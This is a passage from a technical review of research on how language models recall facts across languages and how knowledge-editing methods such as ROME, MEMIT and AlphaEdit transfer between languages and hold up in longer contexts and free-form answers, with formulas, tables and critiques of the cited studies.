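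$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{s_k - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}, \qquad S = \beta_1\,\text{mean}(\bar{s}) - \beta_2\,\text{sd}(\bar{s})$$

Here sd is the standard deviation, and β₁ and β₂ are fixed weights. The method keeps the neurons whose final score *S* exceeds a set fraction of the highest score.

The rescaling step is puzzling as printed. Suppose one neuron scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in three languages and another scores 0.0090, 0.0085 and 0.0080. Both sets of scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the neurons get the same final score even though the first matters a hundred times as much. The chosen neurons did much better than random ones, so the researchers' code may rescale the scores differently from the printed method.

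Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the probability of the right answer in all seven languages, and doubling their activations raised it. The researchers also doubled the activations on questions that the models had answered wrongly in Finnish, Hungarian, Korean and Japanese. This corrected at most 45% of the errors, for one relation in Finnish with LLaMA3. In one example, LLaMA3 correctly gave the namesake of Istanbul Airport in English, and doubling the activations produced the same answer in all four languages.

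But this does not show that a repair found in one language carries over to another. The method needs the right answer to find the neurons, and it selects those that favour that answer in all seven languages, including the four tested. A more informative test would choose the neurons using only English, French and Chinese and then try them in Finnish. The errors may also include facts that the model had not learned in any language.

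The weight edits also changed most answers to unrelated questions, which weakens the results. Zeroing the weights of the chosen neurons in LLaMA3 removed the answer in 68% of cases on average, compared with 41% for random neurons, but it changed 90% of unrelated answers. Writing a new answer into the weights produced that answer 72% of the time with the chosen neurons and 46% with random ones, and 88% of unrelated answers changed. Since editing random neurons produced the new answer almost half the time, the method may be pushing the model towards that answer whatever the question.

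The chosen neurons may also have most of their influence late in the network, since a large share of them were in the last few layers. Such neurons could make an answer more likely without storing the fact. The subject neurons that Yona and colleagues found in early layers are better candidates for a shared stage of recall.

### Facts shared between languages or learned twice

A model can answer correctly in two languages because it shares the fact between them or because it learned the fact separately from each. To distinguish these possibilities, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. They trained several versions, each with different sentences removed from the Persian text.

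The test covers 500 facts. For each, the model has to rank the right answer above four plausible alternatives, such as other large cities in the same country. The table shows how often each version was also right in Persian on the facts it got right in English.

| Persian training text | Also right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 39.9% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 48.9% |
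| Complete | 59.7% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 61.6% |

The model with no Persian training scored 27.5%, which is a better baseline than the 20% expected from guessing. Training on Persian text that never mentioned the subjects added about 12 points, and restoring those mentions added another 20. In this model, more of the success in Persian came from Persian text about the subject than from sharing between languages. The last row shows that the drop without those mentions was not due to having less text.

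The third row shows that removing every sentence containing both the subject and the answer was not enough to keep a fact out of the training data, probably because the model could still connect the two across neighbouring sentences.

Unfamiliar names do not seem to be the main obstacle. When Oji and colleagues replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones containing the subject's name, the figure fell from 39.9% to 35.6%. How often the subject appeared in the English text mattered more. With all Persian mentions removed, subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions stayed near the baseline, while those with one to ten million reached 51%. The model with the complete Persian text still did better on this second group, reaching 82%.

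*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar link between frequency and recall within individual languages. In Russian, for example, a model recalled facts almost perfectly if they occurred more than 1,000 times in its training data. This is a correlation, and frequent facts may be easier to recall for other reasons. Oji and colleagues changed the training data itself, so their results are stronger evidence that a model often has to learn a fact separately in each language.

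Their result comes from one small model and two languages with different scripts, so sharing may be more common elsewhere. But larger models have the same general problem. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that leading models often failed to recall facts in one language that they could recall in another.

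These tests measure answers, so they do not show whether a fact learned in two languages is stored in one place or two. Their results still limit what can be expected of a shared repair. If the Persian name of a subject does not lead the model to what it learned in English, strengthening the English lookup will not help it answer the question in Persian.

### Whether English gives the best access

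If models recalled every fact through English, translating a question into English should be the best way to get the answer. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used general facts that Wikipedia covers in all the tested languages, and local facts about subjects with an article in only one. The table shows the gain in percentage points over answering immediately in the language of the question.

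| Language of reasoning | General facts | Local facts |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | +7 | +6 |
| English | +12 | +9 |
| Language chosen by the model | +16 | +15 |

Reasoning in English helped, but letting the model choose the language helped more, especially for local facts. Even on general questions asked in English, accuracy was 72.6% with reasoning in English and 75.5% when the model could choose.

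Trying several languages helped more than making the same number of attempts in one. On the general facts, 13 attempts in the language of the question produced at least one right answer for 76% of questions, while one attempt in each of 13 languages did so for 86%. Some facts therefore seem easier to recall in one language than in another.

Part of the gain on local facts may have come from making the model reason about where the fact came from before choosing a language, rather than from the language itself. The model answered 53.1% of questions correctly when it chose the language, slightly more than the 51.0% when the researchers gave it the right source language. On general facts, though, a plain instruction to choose a language worked equally well. These models also wrote out their reasoning, so the results do not show which components a model uses when it answers immediately.

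Further training also suggests that models differ in how much they share facts across languages. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two models on questions about the same facts in 12 languages and tested them on new facts. Ordinary supervised training raised the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B, which had learned mostly from English, by about 4 points, but the proportion of facts it got right in all 12 languages only rose from 1.7% to 1.8%. In the more multilingual Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points and that proportion rose from 5.3% to 8.7%.

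von Rad and colleagues suggest that improvements spread between languages more easily when the model already represents them in similar ways. A repair found in one language might then carry over better in Qwen than in OLMo, even if both repairs work equally well in the language used to find them.

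## Why a fact edited in one language often stays unchanged in another

Lu and colleagues added the same vectors to every prompt, so their repairs could work in several languages without locating a fact in any of them. A weight edit, by contrast, should change the answer about one subject and no others, but it often changes that answer only in the language used for the edit. This is surprising if models recall facts through a stage that all languages share, as in the English-centred account, because an edit at that stage should affect every language.

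### Early results

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that edits often failed to carry over between languages in LLaMA models with extra Chinese training. They translated an English question set into Chinese, edited facts in one language and tested them in both. After English edits with the ROME method, one model gave exactly the new answer to 88% of reworded English questions but only 7% of Chinese ones. After Chinese edits, it did so for 40% of reworded Chinese questions and 9% of English ones.

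IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, did far better. Given the fact in English, the model answered 70% of the Chinese questions exactly as intended. The model could therefore use an English statement to answer a Chinese question, but the weight edits did not make it do so.

Edits carry over better between European languages. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) used ROME to edit two models and checked the text the models generated. English edits produced the new answer in German, Spanish, Italian and French 45–57% of the time, compared with 81–87% for edits made directly in those languages. English edits almost never worked in Tamil and Kannada. But the team used a different model for each of these two languages, and even direct edits succeeded less than half the time, so language alone doesn't explain the difference.

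### Chinese and English edits in CLM-Bench

Test sets translated from English contain few subjects that matter mainly to speakers of other languages. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) therefore built *CLM-Bench* from Chinese. They used a language model to generate facts in 24 fields, such as Chinese literature and history, along with English versions, and had reviewers check them. The test set has 1,010 Chinese-English pairs, each with a false answer to insert as the edit.

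The main results use MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In Llama3-8B, 1,000 edits made in Chinese scored 63% in Chinese and 20% in English. Edits made in English scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese.

The 44% probably doesn't reflect partial transfer. The score counts matching tokens, so a wrong answer can earn some credit. PMET, a related method, scored 42–43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whether the edits were in Chinese, English or both. An unedited model would probably score about the same, in which case MEMIT's edits hardly transferred in either direction.

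When Hu and colleagues used MEMIT to insert each fact in both languages at once, the edits scored 63% in Chinese and 73% in English, nearly the same as separate edits. But in Mistral-7B, Chinese edits scored only 7% in Chinese, and edits in both languages at once did no better.

To explain the independence, they compared the changes MEMIT made to the weights of layer 12. The cosine similarity between the Chinese and English changes was only 0.027–0.042, so they were nearly at right angles. The change from the mixed edits was almost identical to the sum of the two, with a cosine similarity above 0.976. The researchers conclude that current models store multilingual knowledge in separate subspaces.

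These measurements are weaker evidence about storage than they seem. For a single fact, the change to the matrix is the product of the residual *r*, which is what the edit writes, and a vector *u* calculated from the key, which determines when the edit acts. The similarity of two such changes is therefore also a product:

$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2) = \cos(r_1,r_2)\cdot\cos(u_1,u_2)$$

If the residuals have a similarity of 0.3 and the key vectors 0.1, the product is 0.03. We can't tell from this low figure alone whether the edits write different things or just respond to different inputs.

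The near-perfect addition may come from MEMIT itself, which calculates its change as

$$\Delta = RK^{T}\left(\lambda C + KK^{T}\right)^{-1}$$

where *R* and *K* contain the residuals and keys of all the edits, and λ sets the weight of existing knowledge. For a mixed batch, $RK^T$ is exactly the Chinese part plus the English part. Only the expression in brackets differs, and it hardly changes if $\lambda C$ is large. The two changes would then add up almost perfectly however the model stored its facts.

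With more languages, the addition fails. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited 700 facts in each of 12 languages in Llama-3.1-8B. When they calculated MEMIT's changes separately for each language and added them up, the model scored 0% in every language, even though the score included unrelated questions. When each calculation took the keys of all 12 languages into account, the model scored 66% in English and 55% in Chinese. This correction would have made no difference if the keys of different languages had not overlapped at all. The languages therefore share enough for their edits to interfere with each other, but a single edit still may not work in all of them.

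### How far English edits reach

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, separately measured what an edit changes in the model and how much of that change reaches another language. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B using ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that avoids changing the output for common keys. They tested the edited models in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

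The reported efficacy only measures whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, as does the success measure Meng and colleagues used for ROME. The model might still output something else. A model that can't recall a fact in Hindi may also give the new, false answer a higher probability about half the time without any edit.

The table therefore shows how far English edits to CounterFact facts shifted Llama toward the new answer. The middle column gives the typical factor by which AlphaEdit raised the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's, converted from the average logarithms that Verma and colleagues report.

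| Tested in | AlphaEdit efficacy | AlphaEdit change in ratio | ROME efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | × 2,600 | 51% |
| German | 90% | × 100 | 73% |
| Hindi | 59% | × 1.3 | 50% |
| Urdu | 54% | × 1.2 | 47% |
| Chinese | 58% | × 1.2 | 34% |

The ratios show that AlphaEdit's edits had almost no effect in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese but a strong effect in German. Its efficacy of 54–59% in the first three languages therefore does not mean that more than half of the edits carried over.

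ROME's figures provide little evidence about transfer, because about half of the edits failed even in English. In at least 22% of cases, the new answer scored higher than the old one in German but not in English, so a successful English edit can't have carried over. MEMIT did even worse, with 5% efficacy in English.

ROME worked better in Gemma, where its English edits raised the ratio about 13-fold in English, 1.9-fold in German and 1.3-fold in Hindi, but barely changed it in Urdu and Chinese. Chinese edits raised the ratio in Chinese about 2.7-fold. AlphaEdit caused large shifts in all five languages in Gemma, but its Urdu edits moved the English answers much further than the Urdu ones, which looks more like general disruption than the transfer of facts.

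### Splitting the gap into parts

An edit made in English writes the residual $r_1$ for the English key. On a prompt in another language, the layer adds only $\alpha r_1$, where α is the key overlap that also limits ROME's transfer to new names and contexts. Verma and colleagues compare this with $r_2$, the residual that ROME would write if it made the edit directly in the other language. The gap between them is

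$$g = r_2 - \alpha r_1$$

They then split $r_2$ into a part that points along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^{\perp}$$

Here γ measures how much of $r_1$ the other language needs. The two parts of the gap are at right angles, so their squares add up:

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

The first term, the parallel mismatch, is large when the English edit delivers too much or too little of its own residual. The second term is the orthogonal mismatch, which no amount of $r_1$ can reduce.

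Suppose $r_1 = (1, 0)$, $r_2 = (0.3, 0.9)$ and the key overlap is 0.1. The English edit delivers (0.1, 0), leaving a gap of (0.2, 0.9). Squaring its components gives a parallel mismatch of 0.04 and an orthogonal mismatch of 0.81, for a total of 0.85. Raising the overlap to 0.3 removes the parallel mismatch but leaves the 0.81. Raising it to 1 increases the total to 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30, because the English edit then delivers more of $r_1$ than the edit in the other language requires.

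In Llama, the overlap between English and German keys peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 of 32. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, and Chinese was in between. Overlaps were generally lower in Gemma. When MEMIT edited 50 facts together, the edits also interfered with one another. On Hindi and Urdu prompts, the combined signal from other facts' edits was 8–20 times as strong as the signal from the relevant edit, compared with 4–5 times for German.

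The orthogonal mismatch was the larger part of the gap in every language. At layer 20, the length of $r_2^{\perp}$ was 0.88–0.97 times that of $r_1$. To check whether they had edited at the wrong layer, Verma and colleagues chose the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts. This lowered the ratio only to 0.77–0.80, even though choosing the layers this way used information from the target language that an English-only edit would not have.

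They also tried to predict $r_2$ from $r_1$ with three kinds of model, but at layer 20 none explained more than 4% of the variation in $r_2$. A correction that uses only the English residual is therefore unlikely to close the gap, but one that also uses the keys or the identity of the target language might do better.

### What the orthogonal mismatch explains

Key overlap fits the results better than the orthogonal mismatch, which Verma and colleagues see as the main obstacle to transfer. German did much better than Hindi, and its key overlap was 0.21, compared with 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. The mismatch does not explain German's advantage over Hindi, because the length ratio at layer 20 was similar in all three languages, at 0.91 for German, 0.90 for Hindi and 0.88 for Urdu.

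Much of the mismatch also appears within English. For 21 facts, the team calculated the residual for an English paraphrase, the reversed English statement and each translation.

| Prompt | Length of $r_2^{\perp}$ relative to $r_1$ |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.72 |
| German | 0.83 |
| Reversed English statement | 0.83 |
| Urdu | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 1.03 |

The mismatch was 0.72 for the paraphrase and averaged 0.25 higher for translations into Urdu, Hindi or Chinese, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. But ROME edits in other models have carried over to nearly all English paraphrases, so a mismatch of 0.72 may not stop an edit from working.

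One reason may be that $r_2$ is only one of many vectors that would produce the new answer. ROME finds it by optimisation, and a search on another prompt may find a different vector that works just as well. An edit made in Chinese is also optimised to make a Chinese word more likely rather than an English one, so its residual could differ from the English edit's even if later layers can convert either one into the other language.

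The size of the gap also poorly predicts which edits will carry over. Its correlation with the advantage of editing directly in the target language was statistically reliable but weak, at 0.11–0.22.

### Bringing the keys closer together

If low key overlap is an obstacle, raising the overlap should help. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned the MLPs in layers 16–25 so that the same subject had similar activations in different languages, while activations for different facts stayed distinct. They trained on one question set and tested ROME edits on CounterFact. The table shows results for English edits at layer 20 of Llama, before and after this alignment. The last column is approximate because it applies their formula to average values.

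| Tested in | Key overlap | Length of $r_2^{\perp}$ relative to $r_1$ | Efficacy | Total squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 73% → 61% | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 50% → 50% | 0.85 → 1.03 |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 47% → 59% | 0.81 → 0.97 |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 34% → 40% | 0.98 → 1.00 |

Key overlap rose sharply in every language, but efficacy improved only in Urdu and Chinese. Verma and colleagues conclude that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for transfer, because the orthogonal mismatch remains.

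The last column complicates this explanation. The overlap rose well above γ in all four languages, so the edit now delivered too much of $r_1$, as in the example with full overlap. The total gap grew in Urdu, where efficacy improved most, and shrank in German, where efficacy fell. The distance to the directly calculated residual therefore seems a poor measure of what an edit needs to do.

Alignment also changed more than the keys. ROME's efficacy in English rose from 51% to 64%, so the gains in Urdu and Chinese may partly reflect a general improvement in editing. Accuracy on a language-understanding test fell by 4–8 points in every language. In Gemma, alignment made ROME worse in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer.

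### The role of the script

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) used edits to test whether languages share a stored fact within a model. They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, edited the models to give false answers in one language, and checked whether the translated answers appeared in the others. The models had 7 billion parameters and ranged from the multilingual BLOOM to models trained mainly on English.

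The models often answered correctly in two languages, but an edit made in one often didn't carry over to the other. When BLOOM recalled a fact in one language, it also recalled it in a language with another script 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Facts recalled in a Cyrillic-script language were more likely to be recalled in Latin-script languages than in other Cyrillic-script ones, but edits carried over better to other Cyrillic-script languages.

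When facts in Mistral-7B were edited in English with ROME, the edits carried over to 66% of English paraphrases and 41–44% of prompts in French, Italian and Spanish. They carried over to only 8–10% of prompts in Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, and 0–2% in Hindi, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic. Further training in another language made little difference. In a version of Mistral with extra Hebrew training, edits carried over from English to Hebrew 6% of the time and from Hebrew to English 10% of the time.

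Languages with the same script often spell names the same way. Bach's name is the same in a French prompt as in an English one, so the model may process the same tokens and produce a similar key. An edit can then carry over because the name, and sometimes the answer, is spelled the same, even if the model doesn't connect the meanings. Birth and death years, which many languages write with the same digits, also transferred well in this study. Repeating the test using only names and answers that are spelled differently across languages would show how much of the transfer within a script depends on spelling.

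With ROME in Llama, edits transferred poorly between Hindi and Urdu, which share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but use different scripts. Hindi edits moved the logarithm of the probability ratio by 0.73 in Hindi but only 0.07 in Urdu, and Urdu edits moved it by 1.12 in Urdu but only 0.08 in Hindi. German edits, by comparison, moved it by 1.30 in German and 0.88 in English. Verma and colleagues attribute poor transfer to differences in grammar, such as word order, which would predict good transfer between Hindi and Urdu. With AlphaEdit, Hindi edits moved Urdu answers much further, by 0.71, but Chinese edits moved them just as far, so the relationship between Hindi and Urdu probably doesn't explain the shift.

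### Separate storage, separate access or a limit of the editors

*Skill Issue* (2026) cites Ifergan and colleagues as part of the evidence that facts are often "stored twice rather than shared". Separate copies would explain why an edit in one language leaves the other unchanged. But a single store that each language reached with a different key would produce the same result, because an edit tied to the English key would hardly affect the Chinese answer.

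Both main studies leave the link to storage uncertain. Verma and colleagues note that the edited layer need not be where the model stores or retrieves the fact, and that their results do not rule out representations shared between languages. Ifergan and colleagues say there may be several ways to change an answer in one language, each with its own pattern of transfer.

Studies that control what a model learns give better evidence that models store facts separately for each language. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found that models failed to transfer facts between languages because they had formed separate representations of the same facts. The separation began very early in training and depended on how informative the language of a text was and how easily the model could detect it. When Oji and colleagues removed facts from a model's Persian training text, the facts that still carried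 over from English were mostly about internationally known subjects. Facts about subjects from Persian culture transferred much less. These experiments used no weight edits, so the limits of editing methods can't explain their results. But they don't show that large models keep separate copies of well-known facts.

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that making a model forget facts in one language often makes it partly forget them in others, and interprets this as a sign of shared storage. But unlearning can suppress an answer without changing the weights that store the fact, so the languages might share only the later components that produce the answer. Fierro and colleagues' patching experiments are more direct evidence of shared processing, because a relation copied from an English prompt also worked in other languages.

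The editing methods are probably also part of the problem. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all depend on the subject's key, and IKE, which does not change the weights, did much better. But keys can't be the whole explanation, because Ifergan and colleagues found a similar pattern with fine-tuning, which does not calculate a key. In Mistral, fine-tuning on an English prompt carried over to 15–16% of prompts in the other Latin-script languages and at most 4% in languages with other scripts. It also carried over to only 30% of English paraphrases, so it was a weak test.

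A more informative experiment would combine the Chinese key with the residual from the English edit. If the model then gave the new answer in Chinese, this would suggest that later layers can use what the English edit writes, and that the original edit failed because the Chinese prompt did not trigger it. If the model kept the old answer, but a residual calculated in Chinese worked, the two languages would need different changes at that layer. The same test could use a repair instead of an edit, for a fact that the model fails to recall in both languages but can produce under some other prompt. This would avoid making a false answer compete with a correct one in the second language.

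## Whether repairs hold in longer contexts and free-form answers

Researchers usually test a repair on a single sentence and check only the first few words of the answer. In practice, the same sentence may follow several paragraphs of other text, and the model writes a full answer. Putting an article about Sydney before "The capital of Australia is" changes much of what the network computes from that sentence, even though its wording stays the same.

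### What preceding text changes

Text added before the subject moves it to a later position. This matters most if the subject was the first token, which some models represent unusually. Attention also adds information from the earlier text to the subject's vector, so a repair fitted to the old vector may match the new one poorly. The added text may also contain a competing answer, such as "Sydney", which attention heads can copy.

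The subject also has to share the available attention with more tokens. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if it scores "Australia" 5 points higher than each of *n* other tokens, the subject's weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+n}$$

The subject's attention weight is 0.97 with 5 other tokens and 0.23 with 500. Doubling the head's output in the longer text would raise the subject's effective weight to only 0.46, less than its unrepaired weight in the short prompt. Real heads may concentrate more attention on the subject, but a repair of fixed strength can fail in this way even if it acts on the right head.

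### Random prefixes in ROME

ROME averages its key over random preceding texts and also fits its new value to them, which gives the edit some protection against changes in context. Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 of these texts, each 2 to 10 tokens long.

A simplified example shows why averaging helps. Suppose every key is the sum of a part *s* that depends on the subject and a part *c* that depends on the preceding text, with all these parts at right angles. If *C* is the identity matrix, the overlap between a key averaged over *N* texts and the key in a new text is

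$$\alpha = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|c\|^2/N}$$

With $\|s\|^2 = 3$ and $\|c\|^2 = 1$, a key from one text gives an overlap of 0.75, and an average over 50 texts gives 0.99. Averaging removes what is specific to any one text, but it can't help if a long passage changes the subject's own part of the key. This may be why the long passages Yan and colleagues tested still lowered the overlap.

Mixing keys with and without prefixes can ruin a model. ROME's original code used both in the same update formula, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces some failures to prompts that begin with the subject, because the first token's key is abnormal when it has no prefix. Adding random text before the prompt removed the abnormality. Llama and Mistral models avoid the problem because they add a special token at the start. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger*, an edit placing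 China in Antarctica raised perplexity 50-fold, while an edit to "Sri Lanka", which has more than one token, hardly changed it. Such a collapse doesn't show whether the edit targeted the right layer.

### Contexts that point to the old answer

Random prefixes rarely mention anything relevant to the fact. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested edits after sentences that mention something relevant. Its benchmark, CHED, starts from the CounterFact edits and uses Wikidata to find names and terms directly linked to the subject, the old answer or the new one. The team took the ten rarest words in each group and kept the five closest in meaning to the subject or answer. A language model then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words using each one.

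For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the preceding sentence might be about Magic Johnson, who is linked to the subject, or FIBA, which is linked to the old answer. Other sentences name the subject or one of the answers directly.

The table shows results for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with MEMIT and with the team's own method, CoRE. An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and not the old one.

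| Preceding sentence | Unedited model | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Linked to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Linked to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Linked to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

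Sentences that named the old answer reduced MEMIT's success the most, by about half. The strict scoring probably exaggerates this drop. An answer that Jordan plays soccer and used to play basketball counts as a failure, and a sentence about basketball makes such an answer more likely.

The unedited model gave the new, false answer 40.1% of the time when the preceding sentence named that answer. MEMIT raised this rate by 53.5 percentage points, or 89% of the 59.9 points possible. Without a preceding sentence, it achieved 91% of the possible gain. Naming the new answer beforehand therefore made the edit look slightly stronger without increasing the edit's own contribution.

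The content of the text mattered more than its presence. In a separate test that checked only the first 10 tokens, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after sentences linked to the old answer and 92.4% after random ones. When the sentences came from the user in a chat, the rates fell to 73.9% and 87.4%. The chat format lowered success by 5 points even with random sentences, and it widened the gap between random and linked sentences from 5.9 points to 13.5.

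CoRE modifies MEMIT in two ways. It fits the edit using prefixes that contain the subject and both answers, and it penalises differences between the activations that follow different prefixes:

$$L_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\left\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

Here $h_i^\ell$ is the activation at layer ℓ after prefix *i*, *D* is its length, *L* is the number of layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CoRE raised success by about 10 points when the prompt followed sentences linked to the old answer. Some of MEMIT's failures therefore came from how it fitted the edit, as the third view would predict. *SUIT* (2025) also found large differences between methods on CHED. When the text named the old answer, AlphaEdit succeeded 88.6% of the time and MEMIT 73.6%. MEMIT's much higher score in *SUIT* suggests that the two studies used different settings or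 scoring, so their figures aren't comparable.

Text that names a competing answer may also weaken the edit itself. Xie and colleagues selected edits that reverted in such contexts and traced the old answer to late attention heads. Disabling those heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. The preceding text had also weakened the new answer at the subject tokens, in roughly layers 5 to 15.

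### Unrelated filler and the wording of the question

Context can also change the answers of models that nobody has edited. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0% of cases when the question was in a "Q:" and "A:" format, and in 95% when it was worded "Of course, the capital of X is". The false statement was the same in both, so wording alone accounted for the difference.

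Irrelevant text could have a similarly large effect. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The share was only 41% when the passage came before the false statement. A coherent passage supporting the false statement increased reliance on it in all 31 models, but the plant-cell text had no consistent effect. The plant-cell text lowered the share of false answers by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 39 in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral base model.

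Filler can make a model's answers more or less accurate, so researchers need to test the unrepaired model in the same context. Suppose a repair corrects 80 of 100 wrong answers on a short prompt, and the repaired model gets 60 of the same facts right after a long passage. If the unrepaired model gets 50 right after that passage, the repair has added only 10 correct answers out of a possible 50. Its recovery rate has fallen from 80% to 20%, even though the raw score fell only from 80 to 60.

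### Separating a competing answer from a failed repair

Researchers can also test facts that the model normally recalls without any repair. Suppose the model loses half of the repaired answers when the context includes an article that names a competing answer. If it also loses half of the normally recalled facts, the result is little evidence for or against the diagnosis, because the article disrupts ordinary recall too. But if it keeps those facts, the repair is weaker than ordinary recall. Researchers would then need to re-derive the repair in that context, using the same component, to find out whether the problem is the component or the form of the repair.

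Unrelated text that doesn't affect normal facts gives a cleaner test of the diagnosis because it introduces no competing answer. A competing answer is the better test only for repairs meant to counter copying, such as scaling attention against a false statement in the prompt. The position of the unrelated text also helps to locate a failure, because text before the subject can change the subject's vector, while text after it can only affect later stages, such as extraction.

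Unedited facts need testing both before and after the repair. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that a long series of edits changes how a model weighs documents against its memory, even for unedited facts. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a different side effect, in which some attention heads attend too strongly to the edited subject and the model gives the new answer to other questions. To check for this after a repair to the Canberra fact, researchers could mention Australia in a passage and then ask for New Zealand's capital.

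A repair that works in a long context can also fail on a short prompt. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models trained on new facts in longer passages came to rely on the text before each fact and often couldn't recall the fact when that text was missing.

### Teacher forcing

Many evaluations of edits use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it predicts each next one. If the question is who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, the test checks whether the model predicts "Wilhelm" after the question, "Conrad" after "Wilhelm", and "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad". As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, one pass through the model gives all these predictions. In ordinary generation, the model continues from its own words.

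For an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, a common score is the share of correct predictions:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(q,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})=y_t\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's top prediction, *q* is the question, and the term in the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. If each name is one token, a model that would have started with "Albert" can still score two thirds, because the test supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next name.

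Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such methods inflate success. They built a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and tested edits only on questions the model had answered wrongly. The edits therefore had real errors to correct, although these included missing knowledge as well as failed recall. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7b-chat under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Success ranged from 1% for a method that stores edits in a separate memory to 61% for fine-tuning. A corrected version of ROME reached 58.5%.

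The team then separated the causes using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Task instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model generates from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
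| Another language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

ROME's score fell about 8 points when teacher forcing was removed, and nearly 23 points when the answer was allowed to run on. In the earlier rows, each answer was cut to the length of the correct one, which hid any text after that point. Edited models often repeated the answer or added irrelevant or false claims. For example, one correctly gave "April 1st" and then added that it ended at noon on April 2nd.

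If a model gives the right answer and then rambles, the edit has still produced the fact. ROME's 78.3% is therefore the better guide to recall, while the 55.6% is the better guide to how useful the edited model would be. Short tests are a poor way to measure that usefulness, since *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) found little or no correlation between success on short and long outputs.

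Scoring answers by whether they match the expected words can also hide a failure that matters to the diagnosis. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false, and success fell sharply for every editing method. An edit may make the answer's words more likely without making the fact available for other uses. Similarly, a repair that makes "Canberra" more likely whenever "Australia" appears might look successful without restoring recall of the capital.

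### Whether the edited fact is present but unexpressed

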